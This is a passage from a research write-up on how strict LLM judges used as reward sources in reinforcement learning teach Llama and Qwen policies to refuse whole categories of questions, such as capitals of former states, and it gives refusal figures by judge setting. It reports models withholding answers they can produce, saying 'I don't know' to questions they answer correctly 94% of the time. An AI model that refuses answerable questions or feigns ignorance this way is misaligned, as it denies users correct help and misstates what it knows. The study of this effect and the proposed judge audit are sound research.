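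The cause was a handful of verdicts on questions about the capitals of former states, which made up 17 of the 750 training questions. Llama answered 12 of the 17 correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers even though it didn't consider them wrong. At this setting, it accepted only answers it rated above 98% likely to be correct, and it gave Rome, for example, a 96% probability of being the capital of the Roman Republic.

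To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied a judge's verdicts and changed only those on the 12 answers. At a lenient setting, where the judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama refused 5% of the new former-state capitals when all 12 had been accepted and 90% when all 12 had been rejected. At a strict setting, the figures were 31% and 97%, and rejecting only four of the 12 raised refusals to 85%.

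Llama could still produce most of the answers it withheld. When the team blocked the phrase "I don't know", Llama correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to give. It had also become stricter than its judges. Across four strict judges, Llama refused to give between 62% and 95% of the former-state capitals that the judge would have accepted. The judges had doubted these answers to varying degrees, and Llama learned from this to refuse almost the whole category.

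| Source of the reward | Capitals refused, Qwen2.5-7B | Capitals refused, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, default setting | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, accepting 50% of answers | 15% | 88% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, accepting 35% of answers | 82% | 98% |
| Agreement among the policy's own earlier answers | 9% | 11% |

A developer would make the judge stricter because the default setting, though it looks harmless here, accepted so many wrong answers that the policies never learned to admit uncertainty. A majority vote of five judges, set to be equally strict, didn't solve the problem. It still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers and removed 85% of the category for one policy and 95% for the other.

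The overall figures don't show the loss either, because the judges changed which questions the policies refused but barely changed how many. Policies trained with strict judges refused 25.5% of answerable questions, compared with 26.6% for policies trained with equally strict but random rejections.

This matches the earlier distinction between lucky guesses and cues. A judge's scattered mistakes hardly affect how the model answers new questions. When Yue and Vance rewarded wrong answers chosen by an arbitrary rule, only about 1% of the effect on training questions carried over to new ones. When they rewarded long wrong answers, 67% carried over, and when they rejected right answers to recognizable kinds of question, at least 77% did. A judge that favors long answers or tends to reject right answers on one topic is therefore more harmful than one that makes the same number of unrelated mistakes.

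The judges in this experiment answered only "Yes" or "No", without a critique, and had no reinforcement learning on judging, so the experiment doesn't show that learning to reason makes judges doubt whole categories. But the hand-edited verdicts had the same kind of effect as a real judge's, and a policy receives only the reward, so it would probably respond the same way if the rejections came from faults that a trained judge had invented. It is unclear whether this also happens with open-ended requests. One attempt with a different task didn't settle the question, because the judges' rejections didn't concentrate on particular categories.

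Yue and Vance recommend checking the judge before training by having it score answers that the untrained policy gives consistently and counting its rejections by kind of question. If the judge rejects most answers to one kind of question, the policy will probably learn to refuse questions of that kind.
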